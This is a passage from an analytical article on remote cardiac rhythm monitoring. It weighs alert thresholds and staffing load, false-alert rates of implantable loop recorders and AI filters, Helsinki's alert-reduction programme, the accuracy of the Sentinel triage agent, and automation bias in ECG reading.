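Reviewing 370 alerts at 11.3 minutes each takes about 70 hours a day. If staff have only 32 hours, they can review the 170 episodes in the first three rows, which contain 9.0 real events, but not the 200 episodes that each have a 0.3% chance of containing one. Expected misses then rise from 0.3 to 0.9 a day.

The staffing limit has, in effect, changed the cost ratio. A service that leaves episodes with a 0.3% chance of containing an event unread is acting as though a miss were at most about 330 times as bad as a needless review, whatever ratio its policy sets. Reading those 200 episodes would take 38 hours and find 0.6 of an event, or about 63 hours per event. That is less than the 94 hours per event the service said it was willing to spend, which supports hiring more staff.

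Keeping the threshold at 0.2% without hiring anyone can reduce the number of real events found on the day. The queue would grow by 200 episodes a day, and if staff read it in order of arrival, they would get through only 46% of each day's alerts and find about 4.4 real events on the day instead of 9.0. Until there are more staff, the service does better with a higher threshold or a ranked queue.

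The ranking should account for the harm of missing an event as well as the event's probability. Suppose missing asystole is 500 times as bad as a needless review and missing a new case of AF is 20 times as bad. An asystole alert with a probability of 0.3% then has an expected net benefit of 0.50, measured in needless reviews, while an AF alert with a probability of 5% has a net benefit of only 0.05. If some reviews take much longer than others, staff should divide each alert's net benefit by the minutes its review needs and start with the highest result.

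### The daily load for 10,000 patients

The table applies the false-positive rates from Johnson and colleagues' study to a service with 10,000 people wearing monitors, which adds up to 10,000 patient-days every day.

| | Technicians | DeepRhythmAI |
|---|---|---|
| False positives per 1,000 patient-days | 5 | 12 |
| False positives per day | 50 | 120 |
| Review time per day at 11.3 minutes each | 9.4 hours | 22.6 hours |

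The model would add 70 false positives and about 13 hours of reading a day. On the lenient count, it would also avoid about 37 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients, or about 26 a day among 10,000 patients with two-week recordings. That is fewer than three extra false positives for each missed diagnosis avoided, which is worthwhile under almost any weighting of missed diagnoses against false positives.

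These are rough estimates. The interquartile range is 6 to 74 false positives per 1,000 patient-days for the model and 2 to 153 for the technicians. At the upper ends, there would be 740 false positives a day from the model and 1,530 from the technicians. The totals also leave out real arrhythmias and non-critical findings, which someone has to read. The 11.3-minute figure comes from implanted devices, not from the strips in a patch report.

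Insertable cardiac monitors (ICMs) can produce much more work. In *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming*, Fareh, Nardi and colleagues (2025) counted 3.0 transmissions per patient per month among 697 European patients with Boston Scientific's LUX-Dx. At that rate, 10,000 patients would send about 1,000 transmissions a day. Allowing 11.3 minutes per transmission, plus time for clinic visits to change settings, Fareh and colleagues estimated 7.1 staff hours per patient per year.

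A randomised trial that directly estimated clinician time suggests a far lower figure. Fitzgerald, May and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders*, assigned 100 Australian patients to remote monitoring or to office visits. Over about a year, clinicians spent an average of 33 minutes on each remotely monitored patient and 29 minutes on each office-visit patient, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 21 alerts took more than five minutes. Two patients' recorders sent a lot of artefact, but staff could dismiss many of those traces within seconds.

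The two estimates differ by a factor of 13, partly because the median patient in the trial sent only 5.5 transmissions and partly because the trial excluded letters and scheduling. But a fixed 11.3 minutes probably overstates the time needed to review an obviously false alert. A service should measure how long its own reviews take before it plans staffing or buys a filter to save time.

### How many ICM alerts are false

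False alerts are common even though ICMs apply their own detection rules. *Incidence of false-positive transmissions during remote rhythm monitoring with implantable loop recorders* (2020) covers 695 transmissions from 559 patients with a Reveal LINQ at its standard settings. A nurse and an electrophysiologist judged every transmission over four weeks and found that 46% were false in patients monitored for AF, 71% in those who had fainted and 86% in those with an unexplained stroke. The lower share in the AF group is expected, since real AF is common in those patients. Russo (2024), in *False‐positive alarms in patients with implantable loop recorder followed by remote monitoring*, combined 12 reports on 3,305 patients and found that 59.7% of transmissions were false, but the false transmissions came from only a fifth of the patients.

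*Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* (Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues, *JACC: Clinical Electrophysiology*, 2026) compared ICMs from four manufacturers. The study used a random sample of 1,140 patients from 25 centres, about 283 per manufacturer, and physicians judged all 25,826 alerts. The alerts date from January 2022 to March 2023, so devices with later software may perform differently.

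The table compares their results with those of Katapadi and colleagues, who counted non-actionable alerts at 140 American clinics. The Katapadi study may include other models from the same manufacturers, except Medtronic, for which both columns refer to the LINQ II with the AccuRhythm filter.

| Manufacturer | Share of alerts that were real (Kamsani) | Non-actionable alerts per patient per year (Katapadi) |
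|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific | 73% | 13.2 |
| Medtronic LINQ II | 56% | 3.5 |
| Abbott | 51% | 7.5 |
| Biotronik | 23% | 7.1 |

Boston Scientific comes first in one column and last in the other, but the two studies measured different things. Katapadi and colleagues counted correct but repetitive alerts as non-actionable, so a device that accurately reports known AF every day would score well in the first column and poorly in the second. The devices' settings and the patients' reasons for monitoring probably differed as well. A buyer who wants to predict workload needs the number of alerts per patient as well as the share that are real.

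The results also varied by arrhythmia. Only 1% of Abbott's pause alerts were real, compared with 70% of Boston Scientific's, and 36% of Medtronic's alerts for slow rhythms were real, compared with 96% of Boston Scientific's. A 1% chance of a real pause still exceeds the 0.2% threshold, although many real pauses are short and harmless. Few services would want to keep reading 99 false pause alerts for each real one if better sensing could prevent the false ones.

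None of these studies looked for events the devices had missed. Their reviewers read only what the devices had flagged or transmitted. A device can have a high positive predictive value because it flags only the most obvious arrhythmias, so Kamsani and colleagues' ranking does not show which device is safest.

### What filters removed

Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 patients who had a LINQ II with 13,211 who had other insertable cardiac monitors. They estimated that a clinic with 600 patients would receive 2,110 non-actionable alerts a year with the LINQ II and 5,078 with the other devices, or 58.5% fewer with the LINQ II. Using 11.3 minutes per alert and average wages, they calculated that this would save the clinic 559 staff hours and $29,470 a year.

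The AI filter is only one possible reason for the difference. The two groups had different devices, and the researchers did not adjust for age, reason for monitoring or settings. When they compared the LINQ II only with Medtronic's other ICMs, the difference was 50.1%, which is probably closer to the filter's effect, although the patients and hardware still differed. The researchers did not measure the hours saved.

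The study did not check whether the filter had removed real events. It also classed an alert as non-actionable if Octagos, the company that processed the transmissions, dismissed it without sending it to a clinician, so any real arrhythmia that Octagos dismissed by mistake counted as non-actionable. Medtronic paid the publication fee and employs two of the authors, and two others own shares in Octagos.

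*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it covers the same patients before and after the filter was available. Four Scottish hospitals switched on AccuRhythm in May 2025 for 445 patients, nearly all of whom had received an ICM after fainting. Staff saw 2,509 alerts with the filter, 41% fewer than the 4,261 they saw before. The abstract gives the reduction as 29%, but that is the share of alerts the filter removed in the second period (1,007 of 3,516).

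Without the filter, staff would therefore have seen 3,516 alerts, 745 fewer than in the year before. The filter accounts for just over half of the fall. Some of the rest may be because staff changed settings, or because a few patients who had generated many alerts had fewer that year. Disconnected devices may also have contributed, as 104 patients intermittently lost contact with the monitoring system. At one hospital, the number of alerts staff saw rose from 112 before the filter was switched on to 147 afterwards.

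The researchers also report 12 months of monitoring after the 25 May 2025 switch-on, but the paper appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months later. Either a date is wrong or the second period was shorter than the first. A shorter second period would exaggerate the 41% fall but would not affect the 29% figure, which compares alerts within the same period.

Alexander and colleagues did not check whether any of the 1,007 suppressed alerts were real, although there were few enough for the Scottish hospitals to review them all. They also did not assess patients' outcomes. The filter does not suppress episodes that coincide with symptoms, AF lasting more than an hour, or pauses in patients who rarely have them. These exemptions follow the logic of the threshold rule by keeping episodes that would be more harmful to miss. The filter probably still suppresses some real episodes, since SmartECG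 and Implicity's filters rejected between 1% and 6% of them in their tests.

In the Scottish study, 7% of patients, about 31 people, produced more than 90% of the alerts. Checking the signal and settings of each might save as much time as the filter. Alerts are often this concentrated in a few patients. Patients in the Kamsani study had a median of 5 alerts but an average of 23, and patients in the Australian trial sent up to 1,941 transmissions each. *Experiences with implantable loop recorders in syncope patients* (2026) explores scheduled checks based on symptoms as another option for patients with many false alerts. This would suit patients monitored only to find the cause of their fainting, but it could delay finding a silent arrhythmia.

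Clinics can also change the settings on the device. Fareh and colleagues report that after clinics reprogrammed 230 of the 697 LUX-Dx monitors, alerts from those devices fell by a median of 78%. Nearly all the changes made detection stricter, most often for slow rhythms. The researchers do not report whether the stricter settings missed any arrhythmias. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because clinics tend to reprogram a device after it has sent an unusually high number of alerts. The study had no industry funding, but Boston Scientific employs at least one of its authors.

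### Switching off alerts in Helsinki

Helsinki University Hospital reduced its alerts without a machine-learning filter and tried harder than the other services to find out whether patients came to harm. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's first year, 2023, when the clinic followed 3,732 people with pacemakers and defibrillators. The study excluded ICMs. Foundations funded it, and the authors declared no conflicts of interest.

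Where the device allowed it, the clinic always kept some alerts on, including those for damaged leads, a nearly depleted battery and treatment by a defibrillator. It turned off AF alerts from the start for patients with known AF who took a blood thinner. For everyone else, the device sent an alert only after six hours of AF. Staff no longer received alerts for short runs of VT and instead checked for these episodes in each patient's yearly scheduled transmission.

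These settings avoided a lot of review work. Among the clinic's 1,327 patients with Abbott devices, 387 had a total of 5,687 short runs of VT or other fast ventricular rates. The same devices recorded 1,329 fast atrial episodes longer than six minutes, 810 longer than an hour, 439 longer than six hours and 175 longer than a day. A six-hour threshold excludes two-thirds of the episodes that a six-minute threshold would report. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that newer evidence on short AF may require them to revise the six-hour threshold.

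Staff decided whether each alert was relevant. They acted on relevant alerts and switched off irrelevant ones for that patient. If they were unsure, they scheduled an extra transmission one to three months later. The electrophysiologist who had assessed the alert read that transmission. The clinic reviewed 426 extra transmissions during the year, and 35 patients came in for a visit as a result.

Alerts fell by 44%, from 0.07 to 0.04 per device per month. Most of the reduction came from alerts that recurred within a month, which fell by 75%, while new alerts fell by 17%. Three and a half nurses and half of one electrophysiologist's working day were enough for all 3,732 patients. The clinic would have needed 11 staff to meet the recommended minimum of three full-time staff per 1,000 devices.

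Sane and colleagues looked for harm in several places:

- **Deaths.** During the year, 173 monitored patients died. Only 31 had sent an alert in their last six months, and staff had changed the alert settings of 25 of them. According to the researchers, these patients were in end-stage palliative care and the alerts no longer mattered. They linked none of the deaths to a change in settings.
- **Scheduled transmissions.** If the clinic had switched off useful alerts, the yearly checks should have uncovered more problems. About 11% of 3,335 scheduled transmissions needed action, and the share did not change significantly between May and December.
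- **Transmissions started by patients.** Only 60 of 2,113 led to a clinic visit, a share similar to the year before, so there was no sign that patients were noticing problems that alerts should have caught.
- **Incident reports.** Staff filed 55 safety reports at the heart and lung centre. Three concerned remote monitoring, and none involved the alert settings.

The researchers also read the records of patients who had come to the clinic because of a lead problem or a short run of VT, and found no harm from late detection.

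Together, these checks suggest that frequent serious harm is unlikely, but they could easily have missed rarer or slower harm. By the rule of three, the true share of linked deaths could be as high as 1.7%, even though none was found among 173. The yearly checks had little time to reveal a problem, because most patients whose alerts staff switched off in the autumn would not send their next scheduled transmission until 2024. Incident reports depend on someone noticing an error. Sane and colleagues could not review all their patients' records, and they say that earlier detection might have prevented some hospital admissions for heart failure or AF.

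In the paper, the share of alerts that led to a clinic visit or advice to seek emergency care stayed the same while the number of alerts fell, so fewer alerts led to such action. This result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because the share should have risen if the clinic had switched off only irrelevant alerts. Repeat alerts may explain why it didn't, since they made up 119 of the 296 alerts that led to such action, and solving a problem the first time prevents later visits. The clinic could have tested this explanation by comparing all visits for device problems, whatever prompted them, before and after the change.

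The method is also riskier for ICMs, because a defibrillator still treats VT when its alert is off, whereas an ICM only records it. If a clinic waits for the yearly check, newer episodes may have overwritten the one it needed. The safest part of the programme to copy is its handling of repeat alerts, which staff switch off only after someone has assessed the alert and recorded why it no longer matters.

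### Whether false alarms lower the response to real ones

Workload is the time staff spend on alerts, while alert fatigue is a slower or poorer response after many alerts that did not matter. Ten reviewers who share 500 mostly real alerts a day have a heavy workload but little reason to distrust the next alert. A reviewer who gets only 20 alerts a day has a light workload, but may stop expecting a real alert if 19 of them are false. The studies of filters and settings estimated or counted work, but none measured how well staff responded to the real alerts that remained.

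Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospital wards, and much of it is self-reported by nurses. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of 389 nurses, some of them in coronary and progressive care units, where staff watch heart monitors continuously. Five studies used questionnaires and two used interviews. In one of the seven, 95% of nurses said they often felt burdened by alarms, and 59% blamed badly set thresholds. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a wider review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

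These answers show that nurses consider the problem serious, but not how many real alarms go unanswered or how much longer a nurse takes to respond after 50 false ones. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites research in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of computer alerts in some settings. A high override rate is not evidence of fatigue by itself, because overriding a false alert is the right response. The evidence would have to come from the real alerts among those overridden.

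*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) combined a questionnaire with video of nurses responding to critical alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit. Video records what nurses do rather than what they remember doing. But a slow response can have causes other than fatigue, such as a nurse being busy with another baby, so a study of fatigue has to separate the effect of earlier false alarms from that of being busy.

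The hospital findings apply only partly to remote review. A bedside alarm makes a noise and interrupts other work, and a nurse can silence it or look at the patient. A remote reviewer usually works through a list, cannot see the patient and has to open and document each transmission. Noise and interruption therefore matter less, but the expectation that an alert is false probably matters at least as much. A reviewer who has just dismissed 99 false pauses from one device may spend only a few seconds on the hundredth, and if that one is real, nobody at the bedside will notice the mistake.

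A remote service is well placed to test this because its software can record when staff opened each alert and what they decided. The service could add known real episodes to the queue, clearly separated from live patient records, and vary the share of false alerts around them while keeping the total number of alerts the same. If reviewers missed more of the real episodes when false alerts were common, the cause would be fatigue or expectation rather than workload. Until someone runs this test, a service can justify removing false alerts because it saves time, but should not assume that fewer alerts will make its staff more accurate.

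### Smartwatches and home readings

The same trade-off applies to smartwatches, whose users are much less likely to have an arrhythmia. El-Medany and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 94%. If 10,000 people each recorded one ECG and 1% of them were in AF, watches with that accuracy would correctly identify 86 people, miss 14 and wrongly flag 594, so only about one alert in eight would be right. Repeated recordings would add false alerts. El-Medany and colleagues found limited evidence that better detection by wearable devices improves patients' outcomes or saves health services work, and note that it may be unclear who is responsible for the recordings. A clinic that accepts these recordings should decide in advance which ones it will read.

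Home monitors for oxygen and heart rate often trigger an alert whenever a reading crosses a fixed limit. Veritas-RPM, like Sentinel, takes the patient's circumstances into account. One part of the software detects an abnormal reading, six specialised parts look for explanations such as a displaced probe, exercise or chronic lung disease, and a final part decides whether to suppress the alert. Two of Veritas-RPM's three authors work for YouDiagnose, a British company.

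Misro and colleagues tested Veritas-RPM on 98 synthetic cases and report that it suppressed 82 (83.7%). Every case was a false alarm by design, so software that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%, and the test cannot show whether Veritas-RPM would miss an emergency. The researchers also built the cases from the categories of false alarm that the software was designed to recognise, which they acknowledge makes the test circular. The software did worst when a probe fault coincided with a possible medical problem, wrongly escalating all three such cases, although escalating would be the safer error with a real patient.

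The next planned test will use 200 real cases from British monitoring services. Its main criterion for success is at least 40% fewer false escalations than with a single language model. The other stated criteria cover speed and the handling of conflicting signals, and none sets a limit on missed emergencies.

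## Dividing the reading between software and clinicians

An alert threshold determines how many episodes people read. A service must also decide who reads them, whether anyone reads the episodes below the threshold, and whether readers see the software's answer before forming their own. These choices determine which of the software's mistakes a person can correct.

| Arrangement | What a person reads | Errors the person can catch | Errors that stay hidden |
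|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians read everything with software help | The whole recording | False positives and false negatives | Events that both the software and the technician miss |
| Clinicians read what a filter leaves | The episodes that the filter keeps | False positives | Real episodes that the filter rejects, and events that the device never flagged |
| Physicians confirm what software selects | A few strips from a long recording | False positives and wrongly named rhythms | Every event that the software fails to select |
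| Software decides confident cases and defers the rest | The uncertain episodes | Both kinds of error, but only in uncertain episodes | Both kinds of error in confident episodes |
| An agent ranks cases | Cases in order of urgency | Both kinds of error, though late for cases ranked too low | Errors in any rank that nobody reads |

### What a reader of alerts can correct

A clinician who sees only alerts can correct false positives but not false negatives. In the invented example from the first section, 100 of 10,000 patients have VT, and the software reports 95 of them along with 495 false alarms. A physician who reads all 590 reports without error will dismiss the 495 false ones, leaving only correct diagnoses of VT. But the physician never sees the other five patients' recordings, so sensitivity stays at 95%. A physician who wrongly dismisses one real alert in ten will diagnose only about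 86 of the 100 patients.

Clinicians who read only the alerts can therefore lower a service's sensitivity but rarely raise it. They raise it only when an alert leads a physician to open the rest of the recording and find something else. If a company promises that a doctor reviews every alert, that review can protect patients from needless treatment but rarely from arrhythmias the software missed.

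*A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* (van Krimpen, John and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which filters for ICMs removed 42–73% of false alerts and kept 95.6–99.4% of real AF. Even careful clinicians cannot recover the remaining 0.6–4.4% of real AF unless the service lets them open rejected episodes and gives them a reason to. When software selects strips from a continuous recording, the whole signal still exists, so someone can at least go back to it if the patient faints again.

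Technicians who read the whole recording can find events the software missed. At the testing facility that Johnson and colleagues studied, technicians examined the signal at the fastest and slowest heart rates, looked for irregularities in the heart-rate trend and sorted beats by rate and shape. These searches don't depend on the algorithm detecting an arrhythmia, so a run of VT that it labelled as normal might still appear as a jump in the trend.

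The technicians still missed many critical arrhythmias. Two weeks of ECG usually contain more than a million beats, and nobody can look at each one closely. Even technicians who read everything need software to direct their attention.

### The case for software as the only reader

Johnson and colleagues favor replacing technicians with DeepRhythmAI for reasons beyond its higher sensitivity. They say it does not tire and could deliver results almost immediately, while the number of recordings is growing and health workers are scarce. Linda Johnson's co-leader, Jeff Healey, says patients often wait up to a year for long-term ECG monitoring, according to PHRI, the Canadian research institute where both hold posts. These waits affect safety because neither software nor a technician can find an arrhythmia in a patient who does not yet have a monitor.

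The study did not test technicians working with DeepRhythmAI, the obvious alternative to replacing them, but its results allow a rough estimate of what they would add. The technicians found 3.2 critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients that the model had missed. If they found as many when reading after the model, they would have to read about 310 recordings, averaging two weeks each, for every extra diagnosis. They might find fewer if they trusted the model and looked less carefully, or more if it saved them time on routine work. Most services could probably make better use of the technicians' time.

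Healey said that patients and physicians would not tolerate any failure by the software to diagnose a serious arrhythmia. The model does not meet that standard, although it comes much closer than the technicians do.

The strongest objection is that nobody would read most of an ECG recording. Johnson and colleagues compare their proposal with breast screening, where AI can replace the second of two physicians who read each mammogram, but a physician still reads every mammogram. The 167 technicians in the study probably made different mistakes, while a single model is likely to repeat the same mistake in every patient with a similar signal. If a software update made the model worse at recognising one form of heart block, a service without technicians might not notice for months. Regular audits of unselected signal would address much of this risk without requiring anyone to read every recording.

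Because the study covered only one type of recorder, a clinic that uses single-lead patches would also need its own test before it could stop using technicians.

Johnson and colleagues regard the technicians' access to clinical details as an advantage over the model, which makes the model's higher sensitivity more impressive. Their proposal would lose that advantage, because nobody who knew why a patient was being monitored would look at the unselected signal. Technicians would also no longer check the stretches that patients had marked because of symptoms. A software-only service could keep that safeguard with little extra work by sending all marked strips to a physician, whatever the software reported.

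Physicians would also have to remove some of the false findings that technicians now remove. Besides producing more false reports of critical arrhythmias, the model was less precise than the technicians for several milder ones. It found every case of second-degree heart block in the sample, while the technicians found 39%, but only 42% of its reports were correct, compared with 78% of theirs. For short runs of VT, 58% of the model's reports and 85% of the technicians' were correct. Physicians would get a more complete report with more errors to remove, and their time costs more than technicians'. The study compared findings rather than reading times, so it does not show how much of the saving would remain.

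The last objection is that a physician who signs a report on two weeks of ECG after seeing a dozen strips cannot vouch for the rest. Van Krimpen and colleagues want clinicians to remain responsible for clinical decisions and to be able to check what software has filtered out. That is reasonable for the strips a clinician sees, but access to thousands of others is of little use without time to read them. Whatever the law requires, the service should name someone who is responsible for the software's misses and has the staff to audit them.

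### Software that defers uncertain cases

Software can also classify the cases it can label with high confidence and leave the others to people. Van Krimpen and colleagues tested this on atrial high-rate episodes, which pacemakers and defibrillators store when they sense a fast rhythm in the atria. Some of these episodes are AF or atrial tachycardia, a related fast rhythm. Others are noise or far-field oversensing, in which the atrial lead picks up beats from the ventricles.

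The network receives the last ten seconds of each episode's recording from leads in the heart. It estimates the probabilities of atrial arrhythmia, noise and oversensing. The researchers trained four versions on different combinations of data from French hospitals and averaged their probabilities. The software classifies an episode only if the average for one label exceeds 95%. Otherwise, a person reads it.

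Averaging protects against a single version that gives a wrong label a high probability. The average can exceed 95% only if each of the four versions gives the label a probability above 80%. In one example, a version gave a high probability that a real atrial arrhythmia was noise, but the average was only 59%, so staff would have received the episode.

The researchers then tested the combined network on 4,271 episodes from 116 patients at another hospital, in Saint-Étienne. The totals in this table come from the paper, and the other counts are calculated from its percentages.

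| | All episodes | Decided by software | Left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF or atrial tachycardia | 4,235 | 3,905 | 330 |
| Noise or oversensing | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 4,271 | 3,925 | 346 |
| Wrong labels from the network | 36 | 2 | 34 |

The software decided 92% of the episodes and missed none of the 3,905 real atrial arrhythmias among them. The network would have labelled another 27 real arrhythmias as noise, but it deferred all of them to staff. In the two remaining errors, it labelled oversensing as an arrhythmia.

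The 3,905 episodes with no misses were not independent, because six patients supplied 3,125 of the arrhythmia episodes, about three-quarters of the total. A network that recognises AF in one of these patients once will probably recognise it hundreds of times. The rule of three, which would put the true miss rate below about 0.08% if the episodes were independent, therefore does not apply. The researchers also drew one episode per patient from all their test sets, which included 1,155 patients with atrial arrhythmias. In this sample, the network and its separate versions found 98.3% of the arrhythmias without deferral.

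The 92% reduction in workload is also less useful than it sounds. Of the 3,925 episodes the software decided, it labelled 3,907 as arrhythmias and only 18 as false alarms, so most of the saving comes from confirming AF rather than removing false alerts. van Krimpen and colleagues say that a person should check an episode before treatment starts, so a clinician would still have to read a first episode of AF. If staff read everything the software labelled as an arrhythmia, they would skip only 18 of the 4,271 episodes. The software would save more time on repeated episodes in patients already being treated for AF, but Helsinki University Hospital avoided much of that work by switching the alerts off.

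The tests at the other hospitals included far more false alarms. The researchers ran each version separately on patients left out of its training. With the same 95% cut-off, the versions decided 88–94% of episodes and made 66 errors in 9,640 decisions. The published percentages imply that about ten of these errors were missed arrhythmias, out of roughly 8,600 arrhythmias. This estimate is more believable than zero, although the researchers had used data from the same hospitals to choose the network's design.

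Deferring cases to clinicians helps only when the software is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. The software could misclassify an unusual rhythm or a recording from a new type of lead while giving its answer a probability of 99%, and no person would see the error. An audit therefore has to include decisions the software made with high confidence. The episodes deferred to staff are a poor guide to the error rate among the rest, because they are the ones the software was least certain about.

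### An agent that ranks home readings

*From Days to Minutes* describes a test of Sentinel, the language-model agent, on 500 readings from 340 patients of AnsibleHealth, the American company that built it. The readings all came from one weekday in 2026 and included 228 of blood pressure, 195 of blood oxygen and 77 of weight. The patients' average age was 70, and nearly a third had heart failure. The researchers ran Sentinel on stored data and let it look up only information that existed when the patient took the reading.

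Three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated the same readings on the same four levels. Three of the six rated each reading, and the majority rating served as the reference. The researchers excluded 33 readings on which all three ratings differed, leaving 467.

Sentinel gave the top rating to 23 of the 24 emergencies, a sensitivity of 95.8%. Because there were so few emergencies, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99.9%, which is compatible with missing anywhere from one emergency in a thousand to about one in five. Sentinel rated 92 of the 104 emergency or urgent cases as emergency or urgent (88.5%, with an interval of about 81% to 94%). It gave the other 12 a rating that allowed 14 days for review or required no action.

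The researchers compared Sentinel with two simpler systems. One used fixed thresholds, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140 or a weight gain of more than a kilogram in a day. The other flagged values that were unusual compared with the patient's previous 30 days.

| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Patient-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings flagged as emergency or urgent, of 467 | 144 | 250 | 41 |
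| Emergency or urgent cases found, of 104 | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| Emergency or urgent cases missed | 12 | 2 | 85 |
| Other readings wrongly flagged, of 363 | 52 | 148 | 22 |

The patient-specific thresholds failed because if a patient's value is always dangerously high, it looks normal for that patient. The fixed thresholds flagged 106 more readings than Sentinel, catching 10 more real cases and raising 96 more false alarms. By the threshold rule given earlier, those extra reviews are worthwhile if missing an urgent case is more than about ten times as bad as a needless review. Many clinics would probably say it is.

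Sentinel's advantage is in sorting readings by urgency. The fixed thresholds rated all 24 emergencies as urgent, which put them among 250 readings with a 24-hour deadline. Sentinel put 23 of them in a group of 56 that needed contact within an hour. A service could use the fixed thresholds to decide which readings a person must see and Sentinel to decide their order. This would keep the ten extra cases in the queue, but the study did not test this approach.

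### How far to trust the Sentinel study

AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and every author lists the company as an affiliation, including the six clinicians whose ratings served as the reference.

Those clinicians often disagreed. Any two of them gave a reading the same rating only 60% of the time, and all three raters agreed on 43% of readings. One clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another 16%. When the clinicians rated some readings again, they matched their own earlier ratings 76% of the time on average. An "emergency" in this study is a reading that at least two company clinicians considered an emergency. The researchers did not measure what happened to the patients.

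This disagreement also explains the paper's most striking comparison, in which Sentinel found 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians only 60%. The researchers scored each clinician's rating against those of the other two who had rated the same reading, whenever those two agreed. A reading that all three called an emergency therefore counted as three successes, while one that only two called an emergency counted as a single miss, by the third.

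The clinicians had 24 successes in 40 such comparisons. Since there were 24 emergencies in total, all three clinicians must have agreed on eight and split two to one on the other 16. The 60% therefore reflects how often the clinicians disagreed about what counts as an emergency, and doesn't mean they overlooked 40% of emergencies. Sentinel's 39 successes in 40 comparisons come from the same 24 readings as the 23 of 24 result, so they add no new cases.

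One nurse practitioner found 20 of 21 emergency or urgent cases (95%), compared with 91% for Sentinel overall, although the abstract also claims that Sentinel outperformed every clinician at finding these cases. However, the nurse practitioner gave only one of eight emergencies the top rating.

The clinicians' task also differed from ordinary work. They saw a prepared page with 30-day charts, diagnoses, hospital stays, recent calls and a year of notes, but they could not phone the patient. They had unlimited time, but their median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds per reading, compared with 94.5 seconds for Sentinel. A physician cannot read a year of notes in seven seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the difference in tasks may explain part of the gap.

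In one case, an 87-year-old woman's weight of 72 kilograms looked unremarkable at a glance, and most of the clinicians rated it as needing no action. Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before and had gained more than five kilograms in about two days, which suggested fluid retention, and it rated the reading urgent. Of the two physicians who reviewed the case afterwards, one agreed and the other considered it an emergency.

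That review was part of a check on overtriage. Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the majority rating and 38 lower. The two physicians examined the 17 that it had rated at least two levels higher. After discussion, they judged 11 of its ratings justified and 6 debatable, and rejected none. But they could read Sentinel's full reasoning before deciding, which may have persuaded them.

The study reports no similar review of the 38 readings that Sentinel rated too low. Reviewing only the readings rated too high can show that some apparent errors were justified, but it cannot reveal additional errors. The published totals imply that Sentinel rated only two readings at least two levels too low, so the researchers could have reviewed the worst cases quickly. Until someone does, the evidence about needless escalation is better than the evidence about missed emergencies.

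### Automation bias in ECG reading

Clinicians do not always correct the software's mistakes, even when they can see them. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients in whom ECG software had diagnosed one of these rhythms. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Human review is supposed to remove such false positives, but primary care physicians left 36 (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately.

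The Swedish study cannot show how many of those physicians would have made the same mistake without the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is easier to measure in an experiment that changes what readers see. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues recruited 15 junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other fields. Each doctor read the same 100 hospital ECGs three times, four weeks apart, giving 9,000 readings. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnoses.

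In one round, the doctors saw no computer diagnosis. In another, they saw one suggestion for each ECG, and the researchers had deliberately made half of them wrong. Half the doctors did these two rounds in the opposite order, so practice alone could not explain the difference.

The cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of the correct suggestions and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The others accepted 87.5% of the correct suggestions and 42.3% of the wrong ones, although the difference between the groups on wrong suggestions could have been chance. Both groups were more accurate with a correct suggestion than with none, and less accurate with a wrong one. Such advice can therefore improve a service's average accuracy while causing errors that its doctors would not have made alone.

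The software in the experiment was wrong on half of the ECGs, and few real products make mistakes that often. Such frequent errors might have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. The doctors also had no patient history, and they read 12-lead hospital ECGs instead of strips from a worn device. The exact percentages may not apply to remote monitoring, but there is little reason to expect technicians or physicians there to be immune to the software's mistakes.

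Experience offers some protection against wrong software suggestions. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Although the experiment used mammograms rather than heart rhythms, the order of the suggestions resembles clinical use, where clinicians have time to come to trust software that is usually right.

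Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers 159,630 ECGs and reports that physicians changed about 30% of the computer's readings. The rate did not rise steadily with experience. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years 28.4%. A modification rate does not show whether the physician or the software was right. A service that tracks how often staff overrule its software therefore needs an expert reference to tell whether a low rate reflects good software or inattentive staff.

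Asking readers to get a second opinion when they feel unsure will not catch all of these errors. In the experiment by Novotny and colleagues, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. The cardiology trainees were more confident than the other doctors even when their answers were dangerously wrong.

### Keeping readers independent of the software

One possible remedy is to show several diagnoses instead of one. In their third round, Novotny and colleagues gave the doctors four suggestions for each ECG, one of them correct. The doctors did better than with no suggestion, though not as well as with a single correct one. The researchers suggest that having to choose made the doctors think more carefully. But the result is weak evidence for changing a product, because this round always came last, when the doctors had already seen every ECG twice, and because real software may offer four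 wrong answers.

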